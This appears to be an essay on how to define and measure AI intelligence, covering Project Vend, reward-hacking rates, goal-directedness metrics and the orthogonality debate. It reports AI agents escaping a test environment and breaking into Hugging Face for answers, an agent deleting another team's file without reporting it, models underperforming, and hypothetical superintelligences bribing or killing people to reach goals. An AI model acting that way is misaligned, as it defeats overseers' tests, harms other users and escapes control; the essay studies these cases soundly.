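Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-answer score from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. If the model has miscounted the mugs in an image, further reasoning starts from the wrong number. Someone who defines intelligence as good reasoning could blame such errors on the model's perception rather than its reasoning. That defence is less convincing for the 8% of wrong answers in which the model missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version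 of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Chollet's definition explains these errors well, because the model applied a skill where it no longer fitted.

### Running a shop

Exam questions take about a minute each, and nobody pressures the candidate to change a correct answer. Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs, gave a model a longer task. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work.

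The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also persuaded it to hand out discount codes. When one of them questioned why it offered a staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

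Anthropic reported on a second phase that December. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 took over, with better tools for tracking stock and customers, and the business expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thought the most useful change was probably making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

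Anthropic also appointed a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of items given away. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Cash reduced discounts and giveaways but did not control the shop's profit, which was the quantity that mattered.

When Anthropic set up a similar shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters talked the AI into giving away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

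Claudius could explain what was wrong with the discounts, so it had the relevant knowledge. It lacked control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because it didn't reliably hold to its goal when customers pressured it. Ngo can count "run a shop for a month" as a cognitive task, in which case the failure lowers its intelligence too. That reply is reasonable, but it means we can't infer success on long tasks from success on short ones, even when the short tasks seem to be parts of the long one.

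The improvement in the second phase is harder to interpret because Anthropic changed the model, its tools and its instructions together. Nobody can say how much of it came from a more capable model. A checklist can make a shopkeeper more reliable without making her cleverer. If the agent includes Claudius's procedures, then the agent became better at achieving its goal, as Legg and Hutter would measure it. If the agent is the model alone, part of the improvement was in the tools and instructions around it. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones Anthropic used, so the losses are weak evidence of how a current model would run a shop.

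### Getting the score without doing the task

Sometimes a system gets a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure. AI researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI did not prompt any of the models it tested to cheat.

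Yudkowsky's chess player who removes the queen has a real counterpart. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The break-in probably showed more skill at hacking than the correct answers would have. It also defeated the test's purpose, because an answer found that way wouldn't show that the agents could solve the problem.

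The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's report of the results.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
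| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to dismiss, but small ones may mean little. A model that always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others could have the same 4% rate as a model that cheated occasionally in all of them, but it would be much easier to guard against.

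The rates also don't measure only a model's inclination to cheat. Suppose two models both cheat in one out of five runs where they get stuck, and never otherwise. A strong model that gets stuck in 4% of its runs would have a cheating rate of 0.8%, while a weak model that gets stuck in 80% would have a rate of 16%. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore cheat less partly because it gets stuck less often, and its rate could rise on tasks that are too hard for it.

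Cheating can also harm other people's work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. This freed up space as requested, but whoever made the request presumably wanted the other team's work to survive.

The definitions disagree about what such an agent has shown. Legg and Hutter's has the most trouble, because their formula gives an agent full marks for cheating whenever the environment rewards it. They can answer that a test that rewards cheating is a different environment from the one its designer intended, so the agent did well in the actual environment and the designer made the mistake. This answer is consistent, but it means that a high score is good evidence of the intended ability only if the scoring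 has no such loopholes.

Yudkowsky's definition can count an agent that cheats on a test as highly intelligent, since he wanted to credit creative shortcuts. He could add that an agent that has to break into another company's computers must overcome a much wider range of obstacles than one that answers an exam question. Someone who defines intelligence by human abilities would give the cheating agent no credit, because it hasn't used the ability being tested.

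The agent had control of its score, because it brought the score to the value it was aiming for. The people who set the task had less control than they thought. They could get the agent to pursue a high score, but they couldn't rely on it to do the work the score was meant to measure. In this case greater skill at reaching goals can make an agent harder to control, because a more resourceful agent can find more ways to raise its score without doing the task as intended. A low cheating rate is therefore a separate achievement from a high score, and a buyer choosing between two equally capable models has good reason to ask for both figures.

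## Whether the goals must be the system's own

An AI agent that cheats on a test is still pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it. Nearly all AI systems get their goals from people, since developers choose what to reward in training and users type requests. Several definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Ma and Narayanan's, allow for goals set by others. Under these definitions, a navigation app that finds good routes to its user's destination can count as intelligent even if it has no interest in getting there.

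### Sutton on language models

Sutton seems to require more than this. When Patel interviewed him for *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and said that large language models don't have one. These models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Patel suggested that this prediction was their goal. Sutton replied that it doesn't count, because a system that predicts the tokens coming at it has no influence on them.

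Sutton argued that without a goal, nothing makes one reply better than another, so a language model in use gets no signal about whether its reply was right. A squirrel that jumps for a bird feeder learns at once whether the jump worked. A language model has learned what people said in various situations, and Sutton thinks it won't change if a conversation takes an unexpected turn.

Patel objected that a model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton partly agreed, saying that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof and are "in some way given that goal". He also called the reward in reinforcement learning arbitrary, giving the examples of winning for a chess player and getting nuts for a squirrel. So he doesn't require a system to choose its own goals, but he does require that the goal concern something the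 system can affect and that the system learn from how well it achieves the goal.

The case that a model meets the first requirement is weak if the model only imitates text, but much stronger if it writes a program, runs it and fixes the errors. On Sutton's own earlier account, a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps an observer understand what it does, and "it is trying to make the program work" is often the most helpful description of a coding agent.

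The second requirement is harder to meet. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton complains that a language model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) never change while people use it. He calls the models an amazing breakthrough, but says fluent language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Javed, his co-founder at the AI company Oak Lab, mentions an exception, a code-completion model whose developers update it with data from its users. A model can also adapt without new weights, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games. That adaptation lasts only as long as the notes do, so Sutton's complaint about how these systems learn is fair, but it has little to do with whose goals they pursue.

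### Measuring goal-directedness

Whether a system has a goal need not be a matter of opinion. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea by measuring how much better you can predict a system's behaviour if you assume it is pursuing a particular goal.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, each equally likely. The mouse gets a utility of +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For each level of competence, the researchers predict the behaviour that would give that level of success and otherwise be as random as possible. With one decision $d$ in situation $s$, the predicted probabilities are

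$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]} ,$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly utility affects the choice. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always goes to the cheese. If there are $k$ options, the goal-directedness of the mouse's actual policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{k}\right] .$$

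This is the average logarithmic score of the best prediction, minus the score for guessing at random.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score of the best prediction | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

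That last property helps clarify the argument between Sutton and Patel. A language model predicting existing text can't affect the next token, so it scores zero for any goal about what that token is. But it affects whether its prediction is accurate, so it can score well for accuracy. They disagree about whether the goal should be to affect the next token or to predict it accurately.

The measure doesn't depend on who chose the goal. Suppose a courier robot is ordered to the kitchen half the time and to the study the other half, and always obeys. It looks random and scores 0 if you test the hypothesis that it wants to be in the kitchen, but it scores 0.69 if you test the hypothesis that it wants to be wherever the order specifies. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, you can fully measure such an agent's goal-directedness only if you include the instruction in the goal.

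Behaviour also may not show whether an agent wants something for its own sake. If the robot's choices affect its reward only by determining which room it ends up in, the measure will make it look at least as interested in the room as in the reward.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on agents that have to cross a small grid to a goal square while wind pushes them towards a cliff. As an agent's moves became more random, its score fell towards zero. The score of an agent that played perfectly also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, because more policies would then have succeeded. The measure resembles optimization power in this way, which gives more bits for smaller targets. A simple thermostat can get the maximum score, so goal-directedness is not a measure of intelligence.

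The result depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. If you allow any goal concerning an agent's own actions, every agent that acts predictably gets the highest score, because you can say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. The researchers therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text wouldn't be very insightful. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) propose a definition that is easier to compute. They ask whether a policy is close to the best one for many reward functions that give reward in only a few states, and test the definition in toy environments.

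### Do language models try?

Any measure based on success can confuse a lack of ability with a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's performance with what that same model could have achieved. If $R$ is the result of a task, $\pi$ is the model's policy, $\pi_0$ chooses at random and $\pi_c^*$ makes full use of the model's capabilities, then

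$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]} .$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but its towers average only 16 cm, its goal-directedness is $(16-15)/(17-15) = 0.5$. A less able model that could average at most 16 cm would score 1 for the same 16 cm average.

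To find out what a model can do, the researchers test it on the parts of the task separately and then simulate the combined result. Each reading of a block's height has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height, and the model may take any number of readings. For a 9 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.9 cm for a single reading and 0.3 cm for the average of nine.

In other tasks, the model must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, either by naming the arrangement or by building it. In the building version, each step has a 20% chance that a random action replaces the model's choice and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with three, four and five blocks, running each task and each of its parts 30 times.

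Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took significantly fewer readings when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more readings, then started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

The ranking was similar across tasks but differed from the ranking by performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when it also had to work out the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level it was capable of. The researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation to check whether long conversations were causing this shortfall. The models generally did better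 this way than when they had to manage the whole task.

These results support treating motivation and ability as separate, but a low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only its pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and training may also have taught it to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of those goals effectively, just as people put less effort into a job to save energy. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

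Later work also examines the model's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, simple programs that try to read information about the goal from that activity. The agent it studies could pursue a goal someone gave it, and coped well when the researchers changed a task without making it harder or when it had to achieve one thing in order to achieve another. But it was also distracted by goal-like cues that had nothing to do with the task.

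### A person's control of the system

How hard a system works towards a goal matters to its user only if she wanted that goal. One proposal is to judge AI systems by their "effectiveness", meaning how much they add to what a person can already do. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything she could do with Y, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if she can also do at least one thing faster. This is another partial ordering, since neither a translation program nor a spreadsheet is more effective than the other.

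Suppose a user has an AI system do all the work of achieving her goals. In Chin and colleagues' terms, she is the entity and the AI is her system. If she could convey her goals to it perfectly, her success would depend only on its ability to achieve goals, which is roughly intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. Any difference between effectiveness and intelligence must then come from controllability, or how well she can get the system to pursue what she wants. When she does part of the work herself, it is less clear how to separate intelligence from controllability.

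The proposal gives the example of a highly intelligent system that is nearly useless because it always pursues the same goal, whatever you ask for. Suppose a user is equally likely to want any of ten jobs. A single-minded system always attempts the first job and succeeds 99% of the time, while an obedient one attempts whichever job she asks for and succeeds 60% of the time.

| | Success at the goal it pursues | Chance the user gets what she wants |
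|---|---|---|
| Single-minded system | 99% | 9.9% |
| Obedient system | 60% | 60% |

The single-minded system has more control over its part of the world, but the user has less control over the system, so "more intelligent" can't simply mean "under better control". A system can also become less useful to its user as it gets better at achieving goals. If its success rate at the goals it pursues rises from 60% to 90%, but the chance that it pursues the user's goal falls from 95% to 50%, she gets what she wants 45% of the time instead of 57%. A system that is useless to its user isn't necessarily safe, because it could single-mindedly pursue a destructive goal and be very good at achieving it.

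Legg and Hutter could object that the single-minded system isn't highly intelligent. Their environments reward many different things, and an agent that ignored the reward and always made paperclips would do badly in most of them. But the example works under Yudkowsky's definition, in which the standard is the agent's own preferences. It also works when intelligence means what the system could achieve if someone managed to change its goal.

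Effectiveness also depends on what else is available. In 2012, AlexNet, an early image-recognition system, would have let someone sort more photographs than she could by hand. Now that better programs are free, it adds almost nothing, although AlexNet hasn't changed. One remedy is to specify a year and compare systems using the other technology and knowledge of that time. But knowledge is hard to exclude. If everyone learns about a system's scientific discovery, nobody can show what they would have achieved without it.

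### Müller and Cannon's charge

A single-minded system is much more worrying if it is also more intelligent than people. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that such AI could wipe out humanity:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence could have any goal.
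3. So superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence.

The second premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", a general version of the claim that skill at achieving goals doesn't determine what the goals are. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, but much more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. If they are right, the argument is invalid because its premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

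Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reconsider their goals. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips might come to think that this was a mistake, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. The Go program AlphaGo plays better than any person and threatens nobody, because it considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine an improved version, AlphaGo+++, which can work out that bribing its opponent or killing all humans would help it win. They say that on the usual account it can't work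 out that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they find this distinction arbitrary.

They illustrate the two kinds of intelligence with a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general's decisions all serve the aim of winning, so the example shows only that instrumental reasoning can be very broad. A general who asked whether her country should be fighting at all would better illustrate questioning the goal itself.

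### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar point about breadth in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, but thinks it would rarely change that goal.

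Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips considers switching to protecting ecosystems. Until it switches, it can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its present goal will usually produce more, so it keeps that goal.

Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip-maker and destroy every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip-maker changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip-maker agrees, the other AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The paperclip-maker accepts and really changes its goal, because this will result in the most paperclips.

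Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. AlphaGo+++ could consider whether killing people is bad, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. Intelligence should lead it to reject false statements, and he says that for an agent whose only goal is winning at Go, "bad" just means fewer wins. This seems to overlook that the system could also understand what people mean by "bad". His simpler answer is that the system could agree that killing causes suffering and still not care. A commenter makes the same point in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum discussion that Müller and Cannon started about their paper.

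Another commenter there asks you to imagine that you are trapped in a simulation where the other characters aren't conscious, and that all the real people will suffer forever if white loses a certain game of Go. You might bribe or destroy any character who could help black, and you wouldn't care whether winning that way was honourable. Your reasoning would be as good as ever, but nothing in the simulation would matter to you except the game. The example shows how someone able to think about ethics could still behave like AlphaGo+++, although in this case out of concern for the people outside.

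A third commenter offers AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, as a counterexample because it would be superintelligent and would never change its goal. The reply was that AIXI can't show that goals stay stable when an agent reasons about them, because it doesn't reason about its goals. Both sides seem right. AIXI shows that an agent can be extremely good at achieving goals without questioning them, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agent did question them.

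### Whether reflection would change the goal

Müller and Cannon's objection requires more than the ability to reflect. Dung explains in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis must hold that moral reasoning and knowledge limit which final goals a system can have. Häggström divides this view into three claims, all of which philosophers dispute: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them.

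*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* defends something close to this combination, though it puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis at nearly 50%. It argues that if some things are objectively worth pursuing, a mind millions of times smarter than John von Neumann would realize that pleasure is one of them and paperclips are not. If that mind were really rational, it would then pursue pleasure. The step from realizing to pursuing is the hardest to defend, because a person can believe that she ought to give more to charity and still not do it.

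Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip-making AI couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, he replied that an AI that switched goals for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. That answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is trying to show. He concludes that the possibility that all three moral claims are true lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

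A middle position is that some goals may survive reflection while others don't. A commenter in the forum discussion suggests that an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could both become much more intelligent without changing sides, because their loyalties come from history rather than logic. Someone who thought through other combinations of views might abandon them. The same general intelligence has served the mathematician Andrew Wiles, Buddhists seeking enlightenment and Hitler, which shows that it is compatible with very different goals, including terrible ones. These examples don't show that every goal is equally likely, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against using the thesis that a hostile AI is possible as though it showed that one is probable.

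Häggström's argument works best for an agent with one clearly defined goal, which many agents don't have. Someone who wants both a demanding career and time with her children has to decide how much each matters, and neither goal alone settles the question. A language model may likewise have to balance a user's request against habits from its training. Even an agent that only follows orders has to interpret them. For example, if the cleaning robot's owner asked for a tidy flat and it threw away all her belongings, it would have misunderstood her.

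So skill at achieving goals includes questioning whether a subgoal is still worth pursuing, what an instruction means, and which of two aims should give way. It doesn't have to include rejecting a final goal because it is bad. An agent that gave up a rewarded goal on moral grounds would score lower on Legg and Hutter's measure. Müller and Cannon can reasonably want a word for a mind that can reject a bad final goal. But such a mind could also refuse its user's instructions, so if we count this ability as part of intelligence, a system could become more intelligent in a way that makes it harder for others to control.
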